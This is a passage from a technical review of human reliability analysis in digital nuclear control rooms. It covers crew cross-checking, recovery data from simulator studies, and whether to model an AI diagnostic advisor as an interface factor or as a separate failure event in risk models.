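IDHEAS already has a factor with this name, but it describes whether the crew understands the system, which depends on training as well as the display. An operator may know from training that the advisor uses the radiation detectors, even if no screen shows it. Adding a separate factor for what the screen shows would penalize the same lack of understanding twice.

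The two IDHEAS attributes can overlap. In the tube rupture with failed detectors, time pressure gives a 0.45 probability of a failure of understanding. Rating the advisor's behavior as opaque raises this to 0.67, and rating its failure modes as opaque too raises it to 0.90. If the crew's only problem is not knowing which detectors the advisor uses, the second increase is hard to justify. A sensible revision would keep the existing factor, define its levels, and add a weight for decisionmaking if experiments support one.

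Using EMBRACE's interface weight to account for an opaque advisor would extend the weight beyond its meaning, because an opaque advisor could still have a simple screen that is easy to operate.

### A proposal from autonomous ships

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024) argue in *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* that current sets of PIFs do not adequately cover automation. They propose investigating two additions, level of automation and transparency, based largely on their work on autonomous ships and on research into automated vehicles. They say both factors affect the operator's trust and situation awareness, which affect whether the operator takes over successfully when the automation fails.

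A ten-point scale from 1978 describes level of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. An advisor that narrows the diagnosis to a few candidates would be at level 3, one that suggests a single plan at level 4, and one that carries out a valve sequence after the operator approves it at level 5. Level of automation is therefore easier to observe than transparency, though a single product may work at several levels.

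The most useful idea from the ship research is the distinction between passive and proactive takeovers. In a passive takeover, the automation detects that it cannot handle the situation and alerts the operator. In a proactive takeover, it does not detect its failure, so the operator has to notice the danger without help. Cheng and colleagues point out that both can end in the same human error even though the mental work is different. An advisor that warns of unfamiliar readings resembles the first case, and one that gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence resembles the second. An analyst could use this distinction to describe the human failure event without waiting for new weights.

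Other parts of the proposal are harder to apply to the control room. A ship's automation may be steering when the operator has to step in, but the crew in the tube rupture never gave up control, so their error is more likely to be accepting the wrong diagnosis than taking over too late. Cheng and colleagues also take the review of 17 studies as evidence that transparency generally increases trust, but van de Merwe and colleagues did not review trust as an outcome.

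Cheng and colleagues assign no weights in their proposal and leave the size of the effects to further research. They also want to measure trust and situation awareness and include them among the PIFs. If transparency affects performance by changing trust, weighting both would count the same effect twice. An analyst would have to rate only one of them or model the link between them.

There is better evidence that the level of automation affects performance. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. A single weight for "high automation" could not represent both effects.

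### When a clearer display increases errors

Transparency could have the same problem. Suppose the advisor in the tube rupture ranks a coolant leak first, and a new display explains that this is because reactor-side pressure is falling and steam-line radiation is normal. The first reason is true, but the second relies on failed detectors. Together they make the wrong diagnosis more convincing, just as they would a correct one in a real coolant leak.

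In several of the experiments where transparency helped people reject wrong proposals, participants had explicit criteria or constraints for checking a plan, so a clearer display could expose a violation. Here the display doesn't reveal the error, because the evidence needed to detect it is also wrong.

The example below uses invented error probabilities to compare three versions of the display. As in the earlier example of shared sensor failure, the advisor is wrong in 3 percent of ruptures when the detectors work and in 60 percent when they fail.

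| Display | Crew error with right advice | Crew error with wrong advice | Overall error, detectors working | Overall error, detectors failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.188 |
| Ranking with reasons | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.018 | 0.272 |
| Ranking with a warning about unchecked inputs | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.094 |

Adding reasons to the advice cuts the error probability by about a third when the detectors work and raises it by almost half when they fail. The reasons increase errors overall if the advice is wrong more than about 9 percent of the time, by the same kind of break-even calculation as for the aid itself. An analyst who took a weight of 0.65 from tests with working detectors and applied it to tests with failed detectors would estimate an error probability of 0.12 instead of 0.27.

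The time calculation can also hide the harm. If the reasons led crews to accept a diagnosis three minutes sooner, the time required would fall from 20 minutes to 17, and the EMBRACE time formula would give 0.05 instead of 0.12. That credit is reasonable when the diagnosis is right, but when it is wrong, the crew starts the wrong response sooner and may take longer than before to reach the right one.

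The warning about unchecked inputs halves the error probability in both situations, so a single weight would work for that display. But an analyst could rate both improved displays as "more transparent" than the ranking alone, and an experiment that reported only average accuracy might not distinguish between them either. If the advice were wrong in 1.6 percent of trials, both displays would halve the average error rate.

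## Crew coordination and cross-checking

A display that makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing may still do no harm if another crew member questions the diagnosis. Crew members have always relied on each other to catch mistakes. Moving from panels to screens changes how much they can see of each other's work and how much they have to say aloud.

### What colleagues see and hear

In an analog control room, crews did much of their checking without planning it. A board operator who walked to the feedwater panel and reached for a switch showed everyone which system was about to change. The supervisor's paper procedure contained no plant data, so the supervisor had to ask for each reading, and the whole crew heard the answer. If the answer on secondary radiation was "normal", an operator who had noticed a rising steam generator level had an obvious opportunity to speak up.

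In a digital control room, the supervisor can read the radiation level directly from a screen. This is faster and interrupts nobody, but the rest of the crew may not realize that the supervisor has reached the diagnostic step. Board operators also close valves from a small window on their own monitors, so a nearby colleague sees little more than a hand on a mouse.

In *Study on Analysis Method of Operator's Errors of Situation Awareness*, Li, Zhang and colleagues used simulator observations and operator interviews to describe how people keep track of a digital plant. They distinguish an operator's mental model, which is lasting knowledge from training and experience, from the situation model, which is a picture of the current plant that changes as readings arrive. Two operators with the same training can hold different pictures of the same accident if one has been watching containment pressure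 and the other the generator levels. Team situation awareness depends on whether the crew combines those pictures, and operators at separate workstations usually have to speak to do so.

Findings on how crews adapt to digital control rooms are mixed. *Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs Digital Control Rooms*, which uses a literature review and expert interviews, describes operators who focus on their own screens and interact less. *Defining mutual awareness*, a survey of reactor operators, also treats the new pattern of communication as something crews have to adjust to. In a more favorable NRC study, researchers interviewed operators and observed crews in full-scope simulations after a conventional control room had gained computer-based procedures, an advanced alarm system and graphic displays. The new systems supported crew performance and reduced workload, and the crews accepted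 them.

These findings are compatible, because a crew may be talking less only because it has fewer questions to ask. Less conversation matters to a risk analyst only if the missing exchanges would have caught errors, and interviews and surveys cannot show how often they would have.

### Self-checking, peer-checking and dependence

Self-checking means operators find and correct their own errors. In peer-checking, another crew member points out the error so that the operator can correct it. Either kind of error recovery can start from a procedure step, something on the screen, or a person's knowledge of how the plant should behave.

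With both kinds of check, the analyst multiplies the error probability by two recovery failure probabilities. Suppose that, in the valve task under high stress (0.0092), operators miss 80 percent of their own errors and a colleague misses 60 percent of the rest:

0.0092 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0044

Multiplying the probability that the operator misses an error by the probability that a colleague misses it assumes that the two failures are independent. This assumption fails because the colleague may trust the operator, share the operator's expectations, or be looking at the same misleading screen.

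THERP provides five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the probability that the colleague would fail if working independently.

| Dependence | Colleague's failure probability | Result if N = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

With high dependence, even an excellent colleague misses at least half of the errors. The analyst's choice of dependence level can therefore matter more than the colleague's skill.

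### Recoveries in the HuREX recordings

The Korean simulator records include errors that crews corrected as well as errors that they did not. KAERI's EMBRACE method counts every error as one opportunity for recovery and combines self-checking with peer-checking. It also pools the tasks within each kind of activity, because most single tasks have too few errors to analyze. Park and colleagues give these counts:

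| Activity | Analog: errors / recoveries | Analog: recovery failure | Digital: errors / recoveries | Digital: recovery failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 17 / 6 | 65% | 27 / 15 | 44% |
| Response planning | 83 / 23 | 72% | 146 / 40 | 73% |
| Execution | 20 / 9 | 55% | 77 / 10 | 87% |
| Situation interpreting | 8 / 2 | 75% | 1 / 0 | 100% |

Only the increase for execution is hard to attribute to chance. A Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.003 for execution and 0.23 for information gathering. The p-value for execution is somewhat too low, because the test treats errors as independent and one crew may have made several. The 100 percent for situation interpreting comes from a single error, so one recovery would have made it zero.

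Digital crews were worse at recovering from execution errors but still left about half as many errors uncorrected per task as analog crews. Analog crews left 88 errors uncorrected in 10,768 tasks (a rate of 0.0082), and digital crews left 186 in 44,568 tasks (0.0042).

### Why execution errors stay uncorrected

In their letter for the NRC, Park and colleagues suggest that interface management, such as finding and arranging screens, could make errors more likely, which may explain the poorer recovery.

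This would explain an increase in errors better than a drop in recoveries. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding of Kim and colleagues that no execution error in the APR1400 records came from screen navigation. The two findings could both still be right if screen work left operators too busy to notice errors that had other causes. To test this, an analyst would need to compare recovery rates for errors made during heavy and light screen work, which the pooled counts do not allow.

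The HuREX definition of an error may also contribute. It excludes cases where operators open the wrong screen and quickly correct the mistake, so the remaining errors are likely to be harder to catch.

The kind of error probably also affects recovery. Of the 77 digital execution errors, 65 were omissions. When an operator forgets to close a valve, nothing on the screen changes to attract attention, whereas closing the wrong valve soon affects a flow or a level. If wrong actions made up a larger share of the analog errors, those errors would have been easier to recover regardless of the interface. This is a guess, because the recovery counts do not separate omissions from wrong actions.

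In a digital control room, anyone can call up a reading to check it, but it is harder to see what a colleague is operating. This would help information gathering and hurt execution, which fits the overall pattern reasonably well. Testing this explanation would require counting self-checking and peer-checking separately.

### Single operators and the cause-based multipliers

The SHEEP experiments isolate self-checking because each participant worked alone. The table adds up the published counts for all activities.

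| Simulator | Participants | Errors | Self-recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor | Students | 68 | 6 |
| Rancor | Licensed operators | 52 | 12 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | Students | 82 | 0 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | Licensed operators | 27 | 3 |

Licensed operators recovered from their errors more often than students did, but still missed most of them. On Rancor, some participants noticed an error within seconds. One student handling a tube rupture stopped both feedwater pumps instead of only the one serving the damaged generator, then restarted the healthy generator's pump after five seconds. A licensed operator in the same scenario forgot to close the feedwater and steam isolation valves and corrected both omissions after 44 seconds.

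All three recoveries on the more complex simulator came later, when a procedure step returned to the same equipment or to something the error had affected. Park and colleagues infer that these recoveries may depend more on repetition in the procedures than on expertise. Emergency procedures repeat some checks, since a recovery procedure may go back over actions from the first minutes after a reactor trip. This repetition helps if the operator skipped a valve, but it would not help a crew that rereads the same failed radiation detectors and gets the same false reading.

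The cause-based decision tree method gives far more credit for checking, multiplying an error probability by 0.1 for self-review and by 0.5 for an extra crew member. Petkov (2026), in *Symptom Identification, Modeling, and Context Observation Data Mining System*, lists it among the methods in use at the Kozloduy nuclear plant in Bulgaria.

| Recovery credit | Multiplier | Probability of an uncorrected error |
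|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0092 |
| HuREX, digital execution | 0.87 | 0.0080 |
| HuREX, analog execution | 0.55 | 0.0051 |
| Cause-based, extra crew member | 0.5 | 0.0046 |
| Cause-based, self-review | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Cause-based, both applied independently | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The self-review multiplier of 0.1 looks especially optimistic. It implies that operators fail to recover only 10 percent of their errors, but licensed operators on the compact simulator failed to recover between 83 and 92 percent, depending on the activity.

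Dividing the digital crews' recovery failure values by these single-operator values gives rough multipliers for peer-checking of 0.48 for information gathering, 0.87 for response planning and 0.98 for execution. The multiplier of 0.5 for an extra crew member therefore seems plausible for a misread indicator but very optimistic for a forgotten valve. The three estimates combine data from two simulators and rely on only 12, 6 and 9 single-operator errors respectively, so they are useful mainly as a warning against using one multiplier for every task.

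The digital HuREX figures convert to IDHEAS recovery factors (Re) of 2.3 for information gathering, 1.4 for response planning and 1.15 for execution. Only the information-gathering value falls within the experts' range of 2 to 20 for IDHEAS At-Power.

The simulator figures probably understate recovery in long accidents. Kim and colleagues report that most recordings lasted 3 to 40 minutes, and that most errors occurred early in the emergency, when new tasks kept arriving. The recordings were therefore unlikely to capture a correction by the next shift, a recheck of the procedure once the plant was stable, or an intervention by the shift technical advisor, who monitors the main safety functions.

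An analyst assessing an action with several hours available could reasonably claim more recovery than the HuREX data show. In the tube rupture, the crew has about 30 minutes to isolate the generator, so the short recordings cover most of the relevant period, and a correction by the next shift would come too late.

### Modeling dependence between operators

*Modeling of a Dependence between Human Operators in Advanced Main Control Rooms* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2009) proposes a way to calculate how likely one operator is to recover another's error. It argues that dependence may be more common in digital control rooms because operators share information through the same computerized monitoring or procedure system.

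The model uses event trees, which branch at each point where an operator can succeed or fail. For a simple valve task, one branch might represent the board operator selecting the wrong valve and the supervisor failing to notice. Multiplying the probabilities along that branch gives the probability of an uncorrected error. The model adjusts the probabilities for the situation and adds a dependence value for the operators involved.

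The HuREX counts do not clearly support the concern about shared information, since crews in digital rooms recovered information-gathering errors at least as well as crews in analog rooms. But most of those errors probably involved someone misreading or overlooking a correct display, which a colleague with access to the same display can catch. If the display is wrong, the colleague reads the same wrong value and the check does not catch the error. Analysts should therefore use different dependence values for reading errors and for misleading displays, even when the same two people do the checking.

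### TEAM-SimHRA

Event trees also leave out the conversation in which a crew agrees on a diagnosis. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating that conversation with large language models. Three agents play crew members with high, medium and low authority. In each round, the program adds events from a historical accident, and the agents respond in order of rank after reading everything the others have said.

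A separate language-model agent then scores the dialogue on five measures:

- the delay before anyone identifies the right response
- the share of procedure decisions that are incorrect
- how far the crew suppresses concerns
- whether pressure from the senior agent reaches the lower ranks
- how strongly the crew holds to a wrong explanation

Xiao and colleagues tested the simulation on the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. After they excluded runs whose scores the software could not read, 10 of 23 Three Mile Island runs and 10 of 19 Chernobyl runs met all the historical criteria. In the successful Three Mile Island runs, the average delay was 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in the accident.

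That close match is weak evidence, because a hidden moderator agent steered the simulated crew toward the historical record. When an agent recovered too early or a junior agent challenged a superior too firmly, the moderator sent it a private correction for the next round. In the Three Mile Island runs, the moderator most often corrected agents for abandoning the wrong diagnosis, mainly in rounds 9 to 12. Each round represented about ten minutes, so these corrections came shortly before the crew's historical recovery. Every valid run then had a delay between 130 and 140 minutes, a range no wider than one round.

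The pass rates are not very informative either. Every failed run failed only on the score for incorrect procedure decisions, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent in both accidents. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring method and regard the pass rates as conservative. But if the score is that unstable, a pass mostly shows that it happened to fall within the accepted range. The measure of suppressed concerns was 100 percent in every valid run, so the tests do not show whether it could distinguish a crew that speaks up from one that stays silent.

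TEAM-SimHRA is also less new than Xiao and colleagues suggest when they call conventional methods structurally unable to model team interaction. *Dynamic Behavior of Operating Crew in Complex Systems* had already extended a model of individual operators to simulate team errors and how crews manage them. It used a simplified steam power plant for the simulations and compared the results with theoretical models and empirical studies.

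For now, TEAM-SimHRA is better suited to exploring how a crew's discussion might lead to a mistake than to estimating an error probability. Both test accidents predate digital control rooms, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and all the runs used one language model. A stronger test would be to have TEAM-SimHRA predict how recorded simulator crews behaved, without giving the moderator their results. In early experiments without a moderator, the agents reached the right diagnosis much sooner than the real crew, so relying on unmoderated agents could make misdiagnosis look too unlikely.

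### When two people read the same advice

Suppose the supervisor and a board operator both consult the machine-learning advisor during the tube rupture. The board operator agrees with the supervisor's diagnosis, and the crew treats this as confirmation. If both relied on the advisor's ranking, they may agree only because they read the same screen.

The following example uses invented figures. The advisor is wrong in 10 percent of ruptures. A person who consults it misdiagnoses the accident half the time when the advice is wrong and 1 percent of the time when it is right. That person's overall error probability is:

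(0.10 × 0.5) + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.059

The table shows the probability that the supervisor and the board operator both get the diagnosis wrong, assuming that they settle any disagreement correctly.

| Arrangement | Probability of an uncorrected misdiagnosis |
|---|---|
| Supervisor alone, using the advisor | 0.059 |
| Both use the advisor; analyst assumes full independence | 0.0035 |
| Both use the advisor but judge its advice separately | 0.025 |
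| Both use the advisor, and the board operator tends to defer (high dependence) | 0.042 |
| Board operator uses only the generator levels and feedwater flows, and is wrong 10% of the time | 0.0059 |

An analyst who assumed that the two people's errors were fully independent would underestimate the error probability by a factor of seven, even if the board operator felt free to disagree. Wrong advice affects both people at once, and most of their shared errors happen in accidents where the advice is wrong.

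In the last row, the board operator works without the advisor and is wrong more often than the supervisor, yet catches far more of the supervisor's errors than a colleague who uses the advisor. This holds only if the advisor's fault does not also affect the board operator's evidence.

This kind of check also produces mistaken objections. In the example, the board operator would wrongly dispute a correct diagnosis in about 9 percent of ruptures. The crew needs a way to resolve the disagreement using plant evidence, such as comparing both generator levels over time. If the supervisor overrules the board operator instead, the check loses much of its benefit.

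Waiting two minutes for the check would raise the EMBRACE time part from 0.12 to 0.18, an increase larger than the entire reduction in misdiagnosis. Personal workstations can help because they let a board operator compare the generators, without seeing the advisor's ranking, while the supervisor continues with the procedure. The crew would then need to stop only if the two diagnoses differed.

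## Modeling an AI advisor as part of the interface or as a separate agent

The risk model includes the possibility that a board operator who checks the supervisor's diagnosis also gets it wrong, but analysts have not agreed on how to model a wrong diagnosis by an AI advisor. They can treat the advice as a feature of the screen that makes the crew's job easier or harder (the interface view), or they can give the advisor its own failure events and estimate how the crew responds to each (the agent view).

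### The case for the interface view

The argument has four steps:

1. Only the crew has the authority to isolate the steam generator.
2. Wrong advice can therefore harm the plant only through something the crew does or fails to do.
3. HRA describes influences on the crew's actions with performance-influencing factors (PIFs).
4. The quality of the advice is therefore a PIF, and the advisor needs no failure event.

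Bye (2026) comes close to this view in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper for the PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment. The paper places possible AI applications around the control loop, the functions that directly influence the plant in real time. It puts an alarm filter on the input side of the control room interface, and diagnosis and procedure systems in the room with the crew. A box that bypasses the room represents a fully automatic system. Bye asks whether AI support introduces failure modes that other automation does not, and answers "maybe not", because the human's role toward the technology is what matters. If so, HRA methods that start from the human would still work.

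Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, an abstract for the same conference, also attributes the problem to humans. It describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, as a problem of people and organizations rather than a failure of AI models. The abstract is about AI in safety and regulatory work, where experts usually have more time than a control room crew.

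Steps 1 to 3 are true of the advisor in the tube rupture, but step 4 does not follow from them. The radiation detectors also have no authority, and in this accident they do harm only by misleading the crew, yet an analyst would still enter their failure in the risk model with its own probability. A lack of authority is therefore not a reason to leave something out of the model.

Bye holds that a risk analysis still has to establish what can go wrong with a system and how likely it is, whatever the technology, but does not go as far as step 4. This position is compatible with using an existing HRA method for the crew and a separate failure event for the advisor.

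### The case for the agent view

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. The advisor performs a task, diagnosis, that the crew would otherwise perform alone.
2. It can fail at this task even when every sensor works and no operator has made a mistake.
3. The crew acts differently depending on what the advisor recommends.
4. The risk model therefore needs an event for the advisor's failure, and separate crew error probabilities for right and wrong advice.

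Here the conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone, and both are also true of a faulty pressure gauge. The argument therefore shows that the advisor needs a failure event, but not that it is an agent in any richer sense. Step 1 matters only when the crew and the software exchange information several times and each exchange can go wrong.

Stein's abstract supports both step 3 and the interface view. It reports that even highly accurate systems lead experts to verify less and consider fewer hypotheses, so an advisor can change how a crew works before it gives any wrong advice.

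### The interface model of the tube rupture

In the interface model, the analyst multiplies the crew's unaided error probability by a weight for the advisor. The IDHEAS calculation gave a 0.06 probability that the crew would misunderstand the tube rupture if the radiation detectors were working, and 0.45 if they had failed. If simulator trials with working detectors showed that crews with the advisor misdiagnosed 2.6 percent of ruptures, the weight would be 0.026 / 0.06 = 0.43.

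Applying this weight to the case with failed detectors gives 0.45 × 0.43 = 0.19. The advisor appears to prevent more than half of the misdiagnoses in both situations. (IDHEAS itself does not allow weights below 1.)

### The agent model of the tube rupture

The agent model starts with whether the advisor is right or wrong, then branches on whether the crew accepts or rejects its diagnosis. A crew that rejects the advice still has to reach a diagnosis of its own, so rejection does not end the analysis. The probability of a misdiagnosis is:

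P = (1 − w) × (1 − a) × d + w × [c + (1 − c) × u]

The table defines the five inputs. The values for u come from the IDHEAS calculation and the others are invented.

| Input | Detectors working | Detectors failed |
|---|---|---|
| w: advisor is wrong | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| a: crew accepts right advice | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| c: crew accepts wrong advice | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| d: crew misdiagnoses after rejecting right advice | 0.80 | 0.80 |
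| u: crew misdiagnoses after rejecting wrong advice | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Multiplying along each path gives its contribution to the probability of a misdiagnosis:

| Path | Detectors working | Detectors failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Right advice, rejected | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 0.009 | 0.42 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 0.001 | 0.081 |
| Total with the advisor | 0.026 | 0.53 |
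| Crew without the advisor | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The advisor makes a misdiagnosis more likely when detectors have failed, although the interface model predicted a large improvement. When the detectors work, most of the remaining misdiagnoses come from crews that reject good advice, and an analyst who considered only overreliance would miss these.

The interface model can work in principle. If the analyst had run the trials with failed detectors, the weight would have been 0.53 / 0.45, or about 1.2, and both models would give the same answer. The error is also small when averaged over all ruptures. If the detectors fail in 2 percent of ruptures, the single weight of 0.43 gives a total of 0.029 and the tree gives 0.036. That difference may not justify the extra work when estimating a plant's total risk, but it clearly does when deciding whether crews should use the advisor while the detectors are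 suspect.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) takes a related approach in medical research. It models a person who examines X-ray films for cancer and the computer that helps them as one composite system, and focuses on whether the two tend to fail on the same films. In the tube rupture, the failed detectors raise both w and u, so the advisor is most often wrong in the accidents where the crew would also struggle alone.

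### What each model can answer

The two models differ most clearly in how they treat shared sensor failure. In the tree, the analyst ties w to the state of the detectors, which the risk model already contains. In the interface model, the analyst can use a different weight for each detector state, but cannot tell whether a high weight reflects bad advice or crews that accept it too readily, and so cannot tell whether to retrain the AI model or the crew.

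Risk analysts also rank equipment by importance, for example by calculating how much the risk would change if a component never failed or always failed. In the tree, an advisor that was never wrong would cut the overall probability of misdiagnosis from 0.036 to 0.017, and one that was always wrong would raise it to 0.35. The 0.35 figure assumes that crews would keep trusting the advisor, so it describes a sudden fault better than a lasting one. The interface model cannot produce either number because it has no separate event for the advisor being wrong.

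Loss of the advisor is easier to include in both models, because the analyst can use the unaided error probability, which is 0.068 over all ruptures, nearly twice the aided value. But that figure comes from crews who diagnose accidents without help, and Bye asks whether operators who mostly monitor and review will keep the skill to intervene. If losing that skill doubled their unaided error rate, the error probability after losing the advisor would be almost four times the aided value.

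The tree needs more data, but less than one might expect from its five inputs. Engineers can estimate w by running the advisor on simulated accidents without a crew. Existing HRA methods provide a starting value for u. A few dozen runs in which crews receive wrong advice would give a rough value for c.

The hardest input to measure is d. If crews accept correct advice 98 percent of the time, they reject it about once in 50 runs, so observing even ten rejections would take about 500 runs. The interface model's average error rate of 2.6 percent would also take hundreds of runs to estimate well.

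Bye mentions the "wild idea" of giving operators good and bad advice in random order so that they stay active, which could help with c. This would be hard to defend in a plant, but in a training simulator it would exercise the crew's judgment and produce the missing data.

### Methods from autonomous ships

Researchers at UCLA and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have developed the agent view in the most detail, for ships that steer themselves while operators supervise from shore. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* analyzed only the operators' tasks and failures. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* then introduced the Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) method, which covers the ship and its operators together.

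H-SIA begins with a diagram of the events that could follow a hazard, such as a boat on a collision course. A concurrent task analysis then breaks each event into the tasks that the operator and the ship must perform. According to UCLA Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, this analysis describes both the operator and the ship with the same model of information, decision and action, which researchers originally developed for nuclear crews in accidents. The analyst marks the interface tasks, in which one party sends the other a command, a request or data. The analyst also marks trigger tasks, because their outcome determines whether another task happens.

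*A generic approach to analysing failures in human* (2020) adds fault trees, which trace how a failure passes between ship and operator. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies the task analysis to partly autonomous underwater vehicles and discusses using it to write operating procedures.

For the tube rupture, the analyst would list the advisor's tasks (reading the sensors, ranking the accidents and displaying the ranking) beside the supervisor's (reading the ranking and choosing a procedure). Displaying and reading the ranking are interface tasks. Listing the tasks side by side reveals failures that the four-path tree leaves out, such as a correct ranking that appears after the supervisor has chosen a procedure or changes while the supervisor is reading it.

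In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) look for such failures at each exchange. Their example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends a landing sequence, which the controller can accept or replace with their own plan. The recommendation might change too often, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. A controller who repeatedly has these problems may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it. In a control room, an advisor could therefore be right every time and still give advice that the crew could not use.

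Quantitative data are scarcer. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 16 licensed navigators and 16 gamers supervised a simulated ferry on a canal in Trondheim. The ferry could avoid one boat by itself but not two, so participants had to take over when a second boat approached. The table shows the share who took over in time.

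| Situation | 20 seconds, with warning | 20 seconds, no warning | 60 seconds, with or without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Available time, task complexity and warnings all had significant effects, but navigators and gamers did not differ significantly. Every value is a multiple of 25 percent, which suggests some conditions had as few as four trials. The zero therefore shows that the condition was hard but can't be used as a probability.

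The experiment also quantified only the operators' half of the joint model. The researchers built the ferry's limitation into the scenario and switched the warnings on or off themselves, so the results don't give the probability that the ferry will fail or that it won't warn anyone.

Cheng and colleagues call a computer a "tool" if it executes human commands and a "teammate" if it can handle a situation without human intervention. This distinction concerns who controls the ship. It would place an advisor that only recommends closer to a tool, and therefore on the interface side. For a diagnostic advisor, it matters more whether the advisor can be wrong without the crew noticing, which can happen even if it controls no equipment.

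### NuHF-Claw and the operator's estimated error

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a support system that estimates operator error as it runs and uses the estimate to limit its own suggestions. A neural network first identifies the initiating event from plant readings. Another program then finds the procedure for that event and turns it into a path through the control screens.

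Two more programs then assess the path. One simulates an operator's thinking and movements to predict how long the work will take, which gives the time component of IDHEAS-ECA (Pt). The other uses a large language model to rate the context and estimate the cognitive component (Pc). A Bayesian network combines the results into a risk estimate for the proposed action. If the estimate is low, the system may help the operator find the right screen. If it is high, the system can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator must approve the action before it is taken.

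The safeguard does not address wrong advice. If the neural network mistakes a tube rupture for a coolant leak, the system will select the wrong procedure. The estimated probability of an error in carrying out that procedure would still be low if the operator had enough time and a simple path through the screens. Xiao and colleagues write that automatic diagnosis eliminates the errors of manual diagnosis, but they include no failure event for the neural network's errors.

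Requiring the operator's approval is also a weak protection, because the system requests it when it estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake. The requirement keeps authority with the human, as Xiao and colleagues intend, but an analyst should give little recovery credit for the approval.

Xiao and colleagues ran their test with shutdown procedures on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The paper mentions three graduate students in one place and six participants in another. They compared the predicted times with records of cursor movements and the predicted workload with questionnaires, and they report good agreement. They do not report a trial with a wrong diagnosis, which would be the most important test of the claim that the system can restrain unsafe recommendations.

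NuHF-Claw's designers call its software components agents, but its risk calculation treats them as part of the interface and assumes that only the operator can fail. Adding a probability that the software's diagnosis is wrong, and estimating the operator's response separately for right and wrong diagnoses, would fix the larger problem.

### Features that should decide the choice

The product's name is a poor guide to how to model it. An analyst can answer the following questions by inspecting the system or testing it in a simulator:

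- Can its output be wrong when all its inputs are correct?
- Does it rely on the same instruments that the crew would use to check it?
- Can the crew check the output in the time available?
- How much does the crew's error probability differ between right and wrong output?
- What happens if the crew does nothing?
- Does the output depend on how the crew phrases a request?

A PIF is enough to model the advisor if crews perform almost equally well with right and wrong output. If their performance differs greatly, the model should include a separate failure event, especially when the system shares instruments with the crew or the crew has no time to check its output. The joint task analysis from the ship research is worth the effort mainly when the crew's requests shape the output or control can pass back and forth between the crew and the system.

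Applied to five kinds of system, these questions give different answers.

| System | Failure of its own | Suggested model |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm filter | Hides an alarm that the crew needs | PIF for ordinary use; failure event for hiding a critical alarm |
| Procedure that evaluates its own steps | Connects a step to the wrong instrument | Existing sensor failures, plus an event for a wrong connection |
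| Ranked diagnosis with confidence | Ranks the wrong accident first with a high score | Tree with a third branch for low-confidence advice |
| Conversational assistant | Gives a false answer, or a true answer to the wrong question | Joint task analysis, with failures estimated for each type of request |
| System that acts unless vetoed | Carries out a harmful action | Failure event followed by the crew's failure to veto in time |

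An alarm filter applies a judgment about which alarms are unimportant, even though it seems the simplest case for the interface view because it changes only what the crew sees. The crew cannot reject that judgment if they do not know the alarm occurred. The accept-or-reject branch therefore does not apply, and the analyst should instead ask whether the crew would find the same information elsewhere.

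When a procedure that evaluates its steps with fixed logic is wrong, the cause is usually a bad sensor, which the risk model may already include. Software that also carries out the steps can fail in other ways. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGraph*, describe software that matches procedure text to a map of the control screens and then clicks the controls itself. They built the map by hand, and it stores the position of each button. If an update moved a button and nobody corrected the map, the software could click the wrong control even though the sensors and the procedure were right, so the risk model needs a separate event for this failure.

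Classifying a ranked diagnosis only as right or wrong discards its confidence score. A third branch for low scores lets the analyst represent a crew that reads the ranking, decides it is too uncertain and makes its own diagnosis with less time left. Whether this branch helps depends on how often wrong advice gets a low score, which engineers can test without a crew.

The conversational assistant is the hardest to reduce to one failure probability. Bye notes that some machine-learning systems give the same output for the same input, so engineers can test them much like other software, whereas a language model may invent facts. Its answer can also depend on how the question is worded, so a failure may be partly due to the wording. A supervisor who asks whether the plant has a coolant leak may get a different answer from one who asks what could explain the falling pressure. Bye's idea of confinement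 would make the analysis easier, because an assistant that could only retrieve pages from approved procedures would have far fewer ways to mislead anyone.

The first step of the interface argument does not hold for a system that acts unless vetoed, because the action happens even if the crew does nothing. If the crew is too busy to look at the screen, it accepts the advice by default. The ferry results suggest that the length of the veto period deserves close attention, since a short period was most harmful when participants had a complex task and no warning.

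### Does a separate agent count the same failure twice?

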